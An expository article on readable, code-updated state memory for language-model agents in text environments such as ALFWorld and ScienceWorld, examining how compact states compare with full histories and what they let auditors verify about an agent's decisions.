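# Readable, program-like memory for language-model agents, and whether it makes their decisions easier to audit

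## How language-model agents remember, and what an audit asks of memory

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it reads an observation (a web page, the output of a command, a line of text from a game), chooses an action, and reads the result. The model itself keeps nothing from one step to the next. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this statelessness in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory. The agent's memory is the part of the system that has to put whatever the agent needs to know about earlier steps back into the model's input.

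In most agents, the memory is everything that has happened so far, or a summary that a model writes once the full record grows too long. Some recent designs instead use a small state, which is a handful of named entries, such as the current location or the object in hand, that an ordinary computer program updates. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, argue that such a program gives an explicit account of what the agent keeps, updates and discards. An auditor would then have far less to read and a better idea of what information the agent had, but might still not learn why it acted as it did, which is harder to establish.

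### One household task, step by step

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) opens with a request to put a washed apple in the kitchen fridge. The paper introduced a test environment of the same name, a simulated household with 120 rooms that an agent explores by typing commands. There are six types of task, and most involve finding an object, sometimes cleaning, heating or cooling it, and putting it somewhere. The agent sees only the effect of its last command and what is at its current location.

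The agent starts with the instruction and a list of the furniture. It reasons that apples are often on countertops, types a command to go to the first countertop, and reads that there is a knife there but no apple. It tries the dining table, finds the apple, picks it up, carries it to the sink and washes it. Then it walks to the fridge and opens it. The new observation lists what is in the fridge but doesn't mention that the apple is clean. The washing happened a few steps earlier in another part of the kitchen, so the agent has to get that fact from memory.

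*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop a form that many later agents have kept. At step t, the model receives every observation and action so far as the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) and picks the next action. The fixed model and its prompt together are the policy. *ReAct* also lets the model write "thoughts", lines of reasoning that don't change the environment but join the context for later steps. On 134 ALFWorld games in rooms new to the agent, the best prompt with thoughts solved 71%, against 45% for the best prompt without them. In one game, the agent without thoughts failed to infer from its context that a sink held no pepper shaker, and kept issuing impossible commands.

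### Why the whole history became the default

Keeping the full history is the safe choice. Chittepu and colleagues call it "sufficient by construction" because the system never deliberately discards anything, so nothing that matters can be missing. It also takes no design work. Later systems added reflection on failed attempts, separate planners and libraries of reusable skills, but mostly kept this convention.

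One drawback is that the policy input, the text the model reads at each step, grows longer. Chittepu and colleagues measured this growth in ALFWorld and in a second environment, ScienceWorld. ScienceWorld (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text simulation of ten connected locations in which an agent carries out 30 kinds of elementary-school science task. To find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, for instance, the agent has to fetch the fork, wire it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, see whether the bulb lights, and put the fork in the box that matches the result.

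In every family of tasks tested in the two environments, the full history added 24 to 36 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, which is tolerable over twenty steps. On a longer navigation task in BabyAI, a grid of rooms, the history grew by 48.5 tokens per step, and a single call to the model reached 27,500 tokens at the limit of 576 steps. Because the model processes the whole history again at every call, the total number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an episode twice as long requires about four times as many.

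A full history also creates a problem for whoever reads the log afterwards, because it contains everything the agent could have used without marking what it did use. The apple log, for example, includes both the washing and the knife on the countertop. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace agents' conduct, that even a correct final answer doesn't show which evidence supported it or how memory shaped the decisions that led to it.

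Yao and colleagues suggested that people could inspect an agent's written thoughts to understand the basis of its decisions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which success on tasks such as ALFWorld's depended on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on interleaving reasoning with action or on the content of the reasoning. This finding concerns what raises success rates, so it does not settle whether a given thought influenced a given action. But if the thoughts contribute little to success, their readability is weak evidence that they explain the agent's decisions.

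### What can stand in for the history

The most familiar replacement for the full record is a summary. In the version that Chittepu and colleagues used for comparison, once the context passes a set length, a language model condenses the older part and leaves the most recent turn word for word. The agent works from the full record early in a task and from a summary later on. Anyone can read the summary, but there is no readable rule for what went into it, because a second model call makes that choice afresh each time and may drop or invent something. Memory can also be compressed in other ways. *Resolution as Attention for Efficient Agent Memory Perception* (2026) describes a system that turns each past interaction into an image and shows the agent a sharper image of the interactions that bear more on its next decision.

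A second approach keeps the records outside the model's input and searches them when needed. Luo and colleagues describe several kinds of store: plain text in chronological order, entries that the system compares by meaning, tables, and networks of people and things. At each step the system uses the current observation to fetch a few items, and the agent sees only those. An auditor may therefore find the crucial record in a fully readable store and wrongly assume that the agent saw it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues want the log to include the query, the items retrieved, their original sources and the relevance signals used to select them.

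Other designs store memory as numbers instead of text. Before a language model processes a sentence, it converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *ElasticMem* (2026) explains how a system can add memory at this point by appending extra vectors to those from the text. These extra vectors need not correspond to any word. They take up little room and can preserve fine detail, but according to *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026) such memory "remains largely opaque and difficult to interpret". *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a broad survey, counts low readability as an advantage where the data are private, but where accountability matters it favours memory in text, which people can inspect and correct entry by entry.

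Some agents keep an explicit state that code updates. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one for both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Fixed rules update whatever is certain. For each object the agent has not yet found, the system keeps a probability for every possible place and revises it as searches succeed or fail. The agent can ask where an object is and, in ScienceWorld, get a list of rooms ranked by likelihood. Chittepu and colleagues go further and, from the first step onward, give the policy the state instead of the history. In the apple task, when the agent reaches the fridge, such a state might record its location, that it is holding the apple, and that the apple is clean. An auditor can read those entries and the code that wrote them.

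### What counts as a state

The word "state" comes from the theory of sequential decisions. Its standard model for cases like ALFWorld is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the world has some true condition and the decision maker sees only part of it. The apple may be in a closed cupboard. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, start from the difficulty that the history of observations and actions keeps growing, and study agents that carry a state instead. In the notation of Chittepu and colleagues, the rule for updating it is

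sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁).

The new state depends only on the old state, the new observation and the last action. Anything dropped from the state is therefore lost unless the agent encounters it again.

Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions for such a state to be good enough. Together with the next action, it must predict both the immediate reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. An agent whose state meets both conditions can do as well from that state alone as the best possible agent with the full history. The full history meets them trivially, but a window of the last few steps may not. In the apple example, by the time the agent has walked to the fridge and opened it, a two-step window no longer includes the washing.

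A state in this sense is what the agent must know about the past to act well. It includes the fact that the apple is clean but not the knife on the countertop. Strictly, it also excludes the step at which the agent washed the apple and the message that confirmed it, since the agent will never need either again. An auditor might need both, so a state that is sufficient for acting can still leave out information needed for an audit.

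### Four questions for an auditor

Wang and colleagues separate what happened during a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. These can diverge: in their example, a false memory "can cause an action while supporting nothing". Applied to memory, and with a further question about choice, the distinction yields four things to ask of any step an agent took:

1. What did the agent carry forward?
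2. Does what happened support it?
3. Did the action depend on it?
4. Why did it lead to this action and not another?

The first question is easy to answer when the agent keeps an explicit state, because an auditor only has to print the state as it stood at that step. With a searchable store, the auditor can answer it only if someone logged the search, and with vectors there is no answer in words.

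To answer the second question, the auditor has to go back to the original events, and so needs provenance, the link from a stored record to whatever supports it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes an audit that checks each proposed memory first against the passages cited when it was written, then against a wider search of the earlier history. A memory that fails the first check but passes the second was sound, with incomplete citations. One that fails both is suspect, though not certainly false, because the search may have missed the relevant passage. This kind of audit requires that someone kept the history, which an agent running on a compact state doesn't need to do.

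Provenance does not answer the third question. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) records which earlier memories fed into later ones, but states that these records document exposure and lineage and do not establish that a memory caused a particular action. Establishing that requires an experiment. Chittepu and colleagues hide one group of entries at a time from the policy, rerun the tasks and check whether success changes. This measures the effect on success over many runs, but an auditor usually has to explain a single decision.

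For the fourth question, suppose the agent is still looking for the apple, and its state lists cabinets 3 and 4 as the only places it has not searched. It opens cabinet 4. The list explains why it did not go back to cabinet 2, but nothing in the state explains why it chose cabinet 4 over cabinet 3, because whatever decided that happened inside the language model.

Existing systems support some parts of an audit better than others. Every memory system that Wang and colleagues reviewed at least partly supports tracing how records are written and retrieved, but none fully supports handling conflicts between records or checking them against evidence. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents with lasting memory and similarly found that more effort goes into accumulating and retrieving state than into governing it or recovering from errors in it.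 Both surveys use curated samples and are not presented as exhaustive.

### Readable, accurate, faithful

Readability, accuracy and faithfulness are easy to confuse. A record is readable if a person can tell what it means, and accurate if what it means is true. An account of a decision is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision, rather than just something consistent with it.

A readable memory entry can be false. Suppose an agent tries to wash an apple in ALFWorld and the command fails. ALFWorld returns the message "Nothing happens", but a careless program might still record "apple 1: clean" in the agent's state, simply because the command was sent. If the agent then puts the apple in the fridge because of that entry, "it went to the fridge because its memory listed the apple as clean" is a faithful explanation of the decision, even though the entry was wrong.

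Or suppose the washing worked and the entry recording that the apple is clean is true, but the agent would have gone to the fridge anyway, because the instruction mentions a fridge and it was holding an apple. Explaining the move by that entry would then be unfaithful, even though the entry is readable and accurate. The log could be identical to the log of a run in which the entry did determine the move. To tell the two runs apart, an auditor has to delete the entry and see what the agent does.

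## How a state-update program works

A line of code adds an entry such as "apple 1: clean" to an agent's state, and the entry stays there until another line overwrites or removes it. In Chittepu and colleagues' design, this code is a single Python function that runs once per step, just before the language model picks its next action.

### The update rule

The function is φ in the update rule from the previous section, sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁). It combines the previous state, sₜ₋₁, with the latest observation, oₜ, and the command that produced that observation, aₜ₋₁. Its output, sₜ, is a set of labelled entries, which the system converts to text and places in the model's prompt. The model then chooses the next command, aₜ, the environment returns oₜ₊₁, and the function runs again. By then, the only text left from oₜ is what the function copied into the state.

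φ works from its own previous output so that the system doesn't have to keep the full history. A function that recomputed the state each time would also produce a compact state, but it would need that history as input.

At the first step there is no previous output, so s₀ is empty and nothing carries over from earlier tasks. The system puts the instruction in the model's prompt at every step, so the state doesn't have to hold it. The function also receives the instruction, as an input that stays the same throughout the episode, so it can track mugs and ignore vases in a mug task. Many of the learned programs still copy the target object and its destination into the state, so the model reads them twice.

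Chittepu and colleagues allow only deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same inputs. The program runs repeatedly on its own results, so a random error at one step could spread into every later state, with no history left to correct it. The program consists of text matching, lists, counters and flags. It makes no calls to a language model, so the only model tokens the state requires are those the agent uses to read it.

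A state-update program can still be wrong. If it is deterministic, it repeats a mistake whenever the same situation comes up, which hurts the agent's performance but makes the mistake easier to find.

### A mug task, state by state

The paper includes the central lines of the program learned for Pick & Place, the ALFWorld task type in which the agent only has to find an object and put it somewhere. The example below applies those lines to an invented task. The parts of the state they don't produce, such as the first list of places to search, are also invented. The observations are worded like those in an ALFWorld transcript from *State-OPD* (2026), a paper on training agents for tasks with many steps.

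The instruction is to put a mug in the coffee machine. The opening description lists a cabinet, a coffee machine, a countertop, a shelf and a sink. After reading it, the function returns this state:

```
{"target": "mug", "dest": "coffeemachine 1",
 "phase": "search",
 "frontier": ["cabinet 1", "countertop 1", "shelf 1", "sinkbasin 1"]}
```

The "frontier" is the list of places still to search. The coffee machine isn't on it because a filter at the end of the printed code removes the destination and any place the agent has already searched.

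The agent goes to the shelf and gets the reply "You arrive at shelf 1. On the shelf 1, you see a vase 2." One text pattern matches the words "you arrive at" and captures whatever follows, up to the full stop, as the agent's location. A second matches "on the" or "in the", then a name, then "you see", and captures the rest of the sentence as the contents of that place. The line `mark_searched(view)` adds the shelf to the searched places, and the function compares the contents with the target, which is a mug. The vase doesn't match, so nothing else changes.

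```
{"target": "mug", "dest": "coffeemachine 1",
 "loc": "shelf 1", "phase": "search",
 "searched": ["shelf 1"],
 "frontier": ["cabinet 1", "countertop 1", "sinkbasin 1"]}
```

The vase is missing from the state, although no line deletes it. The line `contents = m.group(2)` puts it in a temporary variable, which the printed code never copies into the state and which disappears when the function finishes. The shelf's removal from the frontier is easier to see, because the filter has an explicit condition, `x not in searched`.

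Next the agent tries the sink and reads "You arrive at sinkbasin 1. On the sinkbasin 1, you see nothing."

```
{"target": "mug", "dest": "coffeemachine 1",
 "loc": "sinkbasin 1", "phase": "search",
 "searched": ["shelf 1", "sinkbasin 1"],
 "frontier": ["cabinet 1", "countertop 1"]}
```

The line `loc = norm(m.group(1))` has replaced the old location with the new one. The list of searched places is now the only evidence that the agent was ever at the shelf.

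At the countertop, the observation ends "On the countertop 1, you see a knife 1, and a mug 2." This time the contents match the target. Since the agent isn't holding anything, the function records where the mug is, changes the phase to "pickup" and runs the line `frontier = []`.

```
{"target": "mug", "dest": "coffeemachine 1",
 "loc": "countertop 1", "phase": "pickup",
 "objloc": "countertop 1",
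 "searched": ["shelf 1", "sinkbasin 1", "countertop 1"],
 "frontier": []}
```

That line removed the cabinet from the state, although the agent had never looked inside it. This is sensible here because the task needs only one mug. If the instruction had asked for two, the same line would have removed the only place left to look for the second.

It also matters to an auditor, who can tell from all four states, but not from the last one alone, that the agent left somewhere unsearched. Anyone who wants to audit such an agent should therefore save the state at every step.

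### What the other programs keep

Chittepu and colleagues learned a separate program for each of ten task types, six in ALFWorld and four in ScienceWorld. The table's last column gives the number of different entries that can appear in each program's state. A particular state often has fewer, because the programs omit many entries when they don't apply.

| Task type | What the state holds | Possible entries |
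|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Location, target and destination, object in hand, places searched and still to search, phase of the task | 11 |
| Look in Light | Where objects are, what each container holds, what is open or switched on, results of examining things, recent observations | 11 |
| Clean & Place | Location, object in hand, where targets are, which objects are clean, contents of containers, places searched, whether the task is done | 15 |
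| Heat & Place | Target and its location, the condition it needs and the one it has, state of containers, phase | 18 |
| Cool & Place | Target and its location, the change it needs, state of containers, places searched, phase | 18 |
| Two Objects | The last 40 actions and observations | 1 |
| Lifespan | Each living thing's identity, location and stage of development, the stage last inspected, inventory, progress | 10 |
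| Forces | The last 40 actions and observations | 1 |
| Classification | Things and their alternative names, contents of flower pots, inventory, locations, some facts and milestones | 12 |
| Genetics | Locations, inventory, settings of devices, connections between objects, stages of plants, failed actions | 15 |

The Clean & Place program also records which objects the agent has cleaned. It flags an object as "clean" only if the last command was to clean it, there was no sign of failure, and the reply contains "you clean" or "cleaned". When the right object is in the right place and condition, the program marks the task as done and shortens its list of searched places.

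Some of the programs remove entries that have gone out of date. For each living thing, the Lifespan program records the current stage of development and the stage at which the agent last inspected it. If a later observation shows a new stage, the program clears the inspection entry so that an old inspection isn't treated as current.

Other programs drop entries once they reach a set number. The Classification program keeps the last six facts and the last ten milestones, so a seventh fact pushes out the first, however important it was. The program for Look in Light stores at most 28 object locations. If there are more, it gives priority to the object in hand and to objects of the kind named in the task. An auditor can read these limits in the code and work out exactly when an entry was dropped.

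The program learned for BabyAI, the grid of rooms, stores the agent's position, which no observation contains. It calculates the position from the agent's turns and forward steps, a method called dead reckoning. It numbers the directions 0 to 3, from north clockwise to west. A right turn adds one to the heading, a left turn subtracts one, and a successful step forward changes one coordinate by one. Starting at (0, 0) and facing north, an agent that goes forward twice, turns right and goes forward again is at (1, 2), facing east. The program also stores the target's last observed position and a short record of doors and failed moves.

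A pair of coordinates is easy to read but hard to check, because it depends on every move so far. If the program once mistook a blocked move for a successful one, every later position would be off by one square unless something corrected the error.

Two Objects and Forces are the exceptions in the table. Their programs are only a few lines long and add the latest action and observation to a list. The only line that discards anything is `history[-40:]`, which keeps the last 40 pairs. In Forces even this line has no effect, because episodes stop after 40 steps, so the "state" is the full history in another format. An auditor of such an agent gains nothing from the program. Chittepu and colleagues take these cases as a sign that their search does not find equally compact states for every type of task. We can't tell from the programs whether these tasks need a long record or the search missed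 a smaller state.

### What the record is complete about

At each step of an episode, the model's input consists of a fixed prompt, the instruction and the current state, sₜ. Only the state changes between steps, so anything about earlier steps that affects the next action has to reach the model through it. An auditor who prints sₜ therefore has a complete record of what the agent carried forward from the episode up to that point. The record doesn't cover what the model learned in training, such as that mugs are often in kitchen cabinets.

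A full history is also complete in this sense, though much longer, and so is a written summary that replaces the history entirely. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps such a summary. At each step, a language model first rewrites a short text about what it believes so far, using the previous text, the last action and the reply to that action. It then chooses its next action using only the new text and the fixed instructions. Printing that text gives an auditor everything the agent carried forward, just as printing a program's state does.

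Anyone with a log of the agent's actions and observations can reproduce its states exactly by running φ over the log from the empty state. If the last state contains a false entry, an auditor can step through the run until the entry first appears and find the line of code that wrote it. They can then correct that line and run the log again to see what the state should have been. This doesn't work with a model-written summary, because the summary may come out differently on a second run.

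Replay reconstructs the agent's state but not how it chooses an action. Chittepu and colleagues' model samples its responses, so it can choose different actions from the same state on different runs. A replay with corrected code shows the states the agent would have had along the recorded path, but someone has to run the agent again to find out whether it would have acted differently.

Replay can also test a program before anyone relies on it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, use a deterministic tracker with the same kind of update rule. In one experiment, they had GPT-5.4 write the tracker for WebShop, a simulated online shop, then replayed it over 15,111 states from recorded shopping runs. The final version passed all their checks, which included separating product titles from the options a customer can select. They note that this does not guarantee it will track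 every future state correctly.

In this design, the tracker keeps a fuller state internally and shows the model only the entries relevant to the current phase of the task. The model also sees the current observation, the previous observation and the previous action. A complete log should therefore contain the exact text given to the model, because the tracker's internal state includes some things the model didn't see and leaves out others that it did.

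### Memory left in the world

The agent's surroundings can also preserve information about the past. In a sample game published by Shridhar and colleagues, the task is to find two remote controls and put them in an armchair. After delivering the first and picking up the second, the agent returns to the armchair and reads that there is a remote control on it. An agent that had forgotten the first delivery could learn about it this way. ALFWorld's "examine" command can also show that an object is clean, so an agent that had forgotten this could find out by taking one more step.

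Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that some other particular observation came earlier. Their example is a reader who folds down the corner of a page and so doesn't need to remember the page number. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing any information about what comes next.

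They also tested simulated agents that had to learn the way to a goal on a grid. An agent that could see the shortest path marked on the ground and had 16 adjustable numbers per action earned more reward than one that had 64 per action but no visible path. *Learning Policies with External Memory* had already described agents that have no internal memory but can set external memory bits, which then become part of what they observe.

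In Chittepu and colleagues' design, information from the environment still has to pass through φ to reach the model, so the printed state remains a complete record of what the model received about the past. But the agent may not have carried all of that information over from the previous state. If an entry is in sₜ but not in sₜ₋₁, it came from the latest step, and the agent may be rereading something it had lost. An auditor has to compare consecutive states to find such entries.

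### When the wording doesn't match

The text patterns are an obvious weak point. Suppose the mug in the mug task is now in the cabinet, and the program consists only of the lines the paper prints. The agent goes to the cabinet and reads that it is closed. The program updates the location and correctly leaves the cabinet on the frontier, since the agent hasn't seen inside.

The agent then opens the cabinet. The reply confirms that the cabinet is open and adds, "In it, you see a mug 1." The second pattern requires "on the" or "in the" followed by a name, but this sentence has "in it". No pattern matches, so the program leaves the state unchanged, with the cabinet still marked as unsearched and no mug recorded. The model reads only the state, so the mug is missing from its input, and the observation that mentioned it is no longer available at the next step.

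Leaving and coming back might not help either. In Shridhar and colleagues' list of reply templates, arriving at an open container produces a sentence with "On it, you see", which the pattern would also miss. The agent could recover only if it happened to try the "examine" command, which would work because its reply names the container.

ALFWorld itself uses the phrase "in it". *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) includes a transcript in which the phrase appears after an agent opens a cabinet. The complete Pick & Place program is much longer than the printed lines and presumably handles the phrase somewhere, because the agent using the program solved about 96% of the test tasks. The example shows how such a failure would happen, but it is not a known fault in that program.

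A change in the environment's wording could have a similar effect. In Shridhar and colleagues' sample games, the agent arrives at "loc 25" rather than "countertop 1", and the countertop is named in the next sentence. Given that text, the printed code would store "loc 25" as the location and presumably add it to the places to search. No observation would report the contents of "loc 25", so it would stay on the list until the agent found its target. The agent might therefore set off to search a piece of furniture that doesn't exist.

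Pattern matching can also record changes that didn't happen. The Heat & Place program first checks for a sentence confirming that the agent heated the object. If it finds neither that sentence nor a failure message it recognises, it records the object as hot based on the command alone. ALFWorld's usual failure message, "Nothing happens", is easy to recognise, but if the environment reported a failure in words the program didn't cover, the state would list a cold potato as hot.

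An agent with the full history would still have the original sentence in its input at later steps and could notice the mistake. Xie and colleagues' agent sees only the current observation and the one before it, so it would have fewer steps in which to notice, and after that it depends on the tracker too. When they reworded the instructions in WebShop, success fell from 76.8% to 72.2%. But they reworded only what the model read, and the tracker still used the original instructions, so the test didn't measure how well the tracker handles new wording.

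A language model writing a summary would have no trouble with "in it". It makes other errors, such as reasoning badly about an observation, and these persist in the same way. Lidayan and colleagues found that omissions and mistakes in the written beliefs carried over into later steps. Their models corrected themselves when a later observation contradicted a belief, but sometimes too late to make up for the wasted turns.

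An auditor can detect the missed mug only by checking the original observation. The state lists the cabinet as a place still to search, just as it would if the agent had never opened the door.

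## When a compact state keeps enough: judging by task success

The Pick & Place program discarded the vase on the shelf, which did no harm because the agent didn't need it, but losing the mug would have ruined the task. What a program can safely discard depends on what the remaining state is needed for. The requirements researchers have set range from predicting everything the agent might see next down to finishing the task.

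### What a state could preserve

One strict requirement is that the state predict the reward and the agent's next observation as well as the full history would. In the apple task, this state must include the knife on the first countertop, because an agent that goes back there will read about the knife again. Sinha and Mahajan's conditions are looser because their state predicts its own next value instead of the next observation, so a state that omits the knife never has to predict it. An even looser requirement is that the state preserve the value of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) prove that a state meeting any of these requirements also meets the looser ones, but not necessarily the stricter ones.

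This ordering extends earlier work on tasks in which the decision maker sees everything and wants to ignore part of it. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five types of abstraction, or rules for treating several situations as one. The first preserves the immediate rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. The second preserves action values under every policy, and the third preserves them only under the best policy. The fourth preserves the best action and its value, and the fifth preserves only the best action.

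*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, Walsh, Li and Littman, shows how much the choice matters. An agent moves around a grid, and its state consists of two coordinates (X and Y), a colour and a counter. It can also advance the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. A state that preserves the value of every action therefore needs X, Y and the colour. Changing the colour is never the best action, so a state that preserves only the best action and its value needs only X and Y. If the state only has to identify the best action, X is enough.

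A planner that works out a new policy using only X, the smallest of these states, can end up with one that is worse than the best policy, because it has to compare the values of actions and X doesn't contain the information needed to do that. This matters less for Chittepu and colleagues, who keep the policy fixed and change only what it reads.

Exact requirements are often too strict to be useful, since two situations are rarely identical. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) merge situations whose action values differ by at most a small amount, ε. They prove that the best policy for the merged states loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value, where γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count.

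Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for histories. Their state may predict the reward and its own next value with small errors, and the possible loss grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task lasts 40 steps and gives a reward of 1 for success at the end. The state predicts the reward exactly, but its predictions of its own next value are off by 0.01 at each step, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes). The theorem then guarantees a loss of no more than 2 × 39 × 0.01 = 0.78, or 78 percentage points of success. The real loss could be far smaller, but this guarantee is too weak to justify deploying an agent.

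Both results also assume that the agent acts optimally on the state it has, which a fixed language model may not do. Chittepu and colleagues know neither the environment's probabilities nor the values of its actions, so they can't check these requirements directly. Instead, they run the agent on the compact state and count how often it succeeds. They call a state sufficient if the same policy succeeds about as often with it as with the full history.

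### The score a program has to beat

Chittepu and colleagues look for the program φ that maximises

J(π ∘ φ) − λT(φ).

J(π ∘ φ) is the success rate of the policy π when it reads the state that φ produces, and T(φ) is the average number of tokens in the policy input at each step. λ, set to 0.0005, is the penalty per token. With an acceptable program, the agent's success rate must also be at least 90% of the full-history agent's, and its input must be shorter than with the search's initial program, which simply accumulates the history.

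On the held-out Pick & Place tasks, the full-history agent succeeded every time and read 281 tokens per step. With the learned program, the agent succeeded 96% of the time and read 82. Their scores are:

- Full history: 1.00 − 0.0005 × 281 = 0.8595
- Learned program: 0.96 − 0.0005 × 82 = 0.919

The agent with the lower success rate gets the higher overall score. At this value of λ, saving 20 tokens offsets a loss of one percentage point of success. The program saves 199 tokens, so it would still have tied with the full history at a success rate of 90.05%. If λ were below about 0.0002, the full history would have scored higher. These figures illustrate the trade-off but did not decide the search's outcome, because the search scored programs on separate training tasks.

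The 90% floor matters more where histories are longer. In Heat & Place, the full-history agent succeeded in 74% of held-out tasks and read 555 tokens per step. The learned program cut the tokens to 172 per step. On the score alone, a program that short could beat the full history while succeeding in only 55% of tasks, but the floor requires at least about 67%.

The floor is a rough test during the search. Each ALFWorld task type has 12 training tasks, and the search runs each candidate program once on each task. If the full-history agent solves all 12, a program can fail one task and still pass, but not two. Because the model's responses vary from run to run, chance can decide whether a program near the floor survives.

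The score doesn't measure how easy a state is to audit, and its penalty on tokens can make auditing harder. The model that writes the programs is instructed to use short names and not to store anything it could recompute. In the Lifespan program, the entries for each living thing are labeled "s", "n", "l" and "is". An auditor has to read the code to learn that "is" holds the stage of development at which the agent last inspected the creature. An auditor could also check redundant entries against one another, but storing them would add tokens.

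### Matching behaviour or matching success

Chittepu and colleagues compare their criterion with two stricter ones. One, behaviour matching, requires the agent with the compact state to choose actions with nearly the same probabilities as the full-history agent. The mismatch, B(φ), is the total variation distance between the two agents' action probabilities at each step, averaged over the histories that the compact-state agent encounters and summed over all steps.

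Performance matching ignores the actions and asks that the two success rates be close, in either direction. The criterion that Chittepu and colleagues use limits only lost success, so an agent that does better with the compact state always passes. When success is a yes-or-no result at the end of the task, the three quantities come in a fixed order:

J(π_full) − J(π ∘ φ) ≤ |J(π_full) − J(π ∘ φ)| ≤ B(φ).

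The first inequality holds because no number is larger than its absolute value. The proof of the second imagines the full-history agent taking over partway through a task:

1. Let the compact-state agent run for a while, then pause it. Work out the chance of success if the full-history agent takes over now.
2. Work out the same chance if the compact-state agent chooses one more action before the full-history agent takes over. The difference is what that one choice cost.
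3. Add up these costs for every step. The chance after one choice is the starting point for the next, so the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is exactly the gap between the two agents' success rates.
4. A chance of success lies between 0 and 1, so a single choice can't change it by more than the total variation distance at that step. The whole gap therefore can't exceed the sum of those distances, which is B(φ).

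The actual loss is often well below the limit in the last step. Suppose the full-history agent opens cabinet 3 with probability 0.7 and cabinet 4 with probability 0.3, while the compact-state agent opens each with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.2. If the chance of eventual success is 0.9 after opening cabinet 3 and 0.8 after opening cabinet 4, the full-history agent succeeds with probability 0.87 and the compact-state agent with probability 0.85. The loss is 0.02, a tenth of the distance. An agent can therefore search a kitchen in quite a different order and succeed almost as often, even though it would fail a behaviour-matching test.

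So for any given tolerance, every state that passes behaviour matching also passes performance matching, and every state that passes performance matching also passes the limit on lost success. The limit on lost success is therefore the loosest of the three criteria, and the smallest state that passes it is no larger than the smallest that passes either of the others. It may be the same size, since one state could be the smallest under all three.

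Results on genetics, one of the ScienceWorld task types, show how the two looser criteria differ. Over three runs, the agent succeeded 86.1% of the time with the learned program and 69.4% with the full history. Performance matching with a tolerance of 10% of the full-history rate allows a difference of about 7 percentage points, so it would reject the program because its success rate is nearly 17 points higher.

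The search does not prove that it has found the smallest sufficient state, so an auditor can't assume that the agent needs every entry.

A compact state judged by task success can also lose information that the test doesn't check. Suppose that halfway through a task the agent reads a note saying that one cupboard is off limits. If the test checks only where the mug ends up, a program that drops the note can pass, and may score higher for using fewer tokens. The full-history agent would still have had the note in its input. A developer who wants the agent to remember such a warning has to make the test fail when the agent ignores it.

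### Two sufficient states for one task

Suppose an agent has to examine a book under a lamp. While looking for the book, it passes a lamp on the desk and another on the side table. It then finds the book on the bed and picks it up. One program remembers the first lamp it encountered:

```
{"held": "book 1", "lamp": "desk 1"}
```

A second program remembers the latest one:

```
{"held": "book 1", "lamp": "sidetable 1"}
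```

With either state, the agent can walk to a lamp, switch it on and finish the task. Neither entry can be worked out from the other, so they hold different information. They are also about the same length, so their scores are nearly equal, and which program a search returns could depend on which it tried first.

Suppose that the full-history agent, which can read about both lamps, goes to the side table in 90% of runs, while the agent with the first program always goes to the desk. The two agents have the same success rate, but the total variation distance between their action distributions at that step is 0.9. Someone who took the first program as a description of the full-history agent would wrongly conclude, in 90% of runs, that the full-history agent relied on the lamp on the desk.

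Chittepu and colleagues' search compares runs of the two agents to find information that a program may have lost, but it works under instructions not to match the full-history agent's actions. The resulting program shows one set of information with which this policy can succeed. The search was not designed to find out what the full-history agent relies on, and that agent may have used different information to reach the same result.

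Sufficient states can also differ in how easy they are to check. Subramanian and colleagues describe a machine that wears out and an operator who must decide when to pay for an inspection. The usual state is the probability that the machine is in each possible condition. They note that the machine's condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement, together with the time since then, is also sufficient. Suppose the machine was sound when inspected three weeks ago and has a 10% chance of developing a fault each week. One state is "sound, 3 weeks ago" and the other is "27.1% likely to be faulty". An auditor can check the first against the inspection log, but needs to know the fault rate as well to check the second.

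In their experiments on language-model agents, Chittepu and colleagues also gave the policy a plain window of its most recent steps, with about as many tokens as the learned state. In Genetics, this window matched the learned state's average success rate of 86.1%. With only 12 held-out tasks, the exact tie means little, but both are well above the 90% floor.

The window also meets that minimum in six of the other nine task types. In two of those six, Two Objects and Forces, the learned program is also a window of recent steps. The window does not meet the minimum in Pick & Place, Heat & Place and Cool & Place, so a state of that size has to be more selective about what it keeps to be sufficient for those tasks.

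### Which agent the state describes

All this limits what the program can reveal about the full-history agent. It matters much less when the audit is of the agent that runs on the program's state. If that state lists the lamp on the desk but not the one on the side table, the agent has information about only the desk lamp. The state is part of the agent's actual input, unlike a finite-state machine that researchers extract from a trained neural network to describe its behavior.

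An auditor therefore doesn't need to show that this agent behaves like the full-history agent, since the two were compared only to choose a program.

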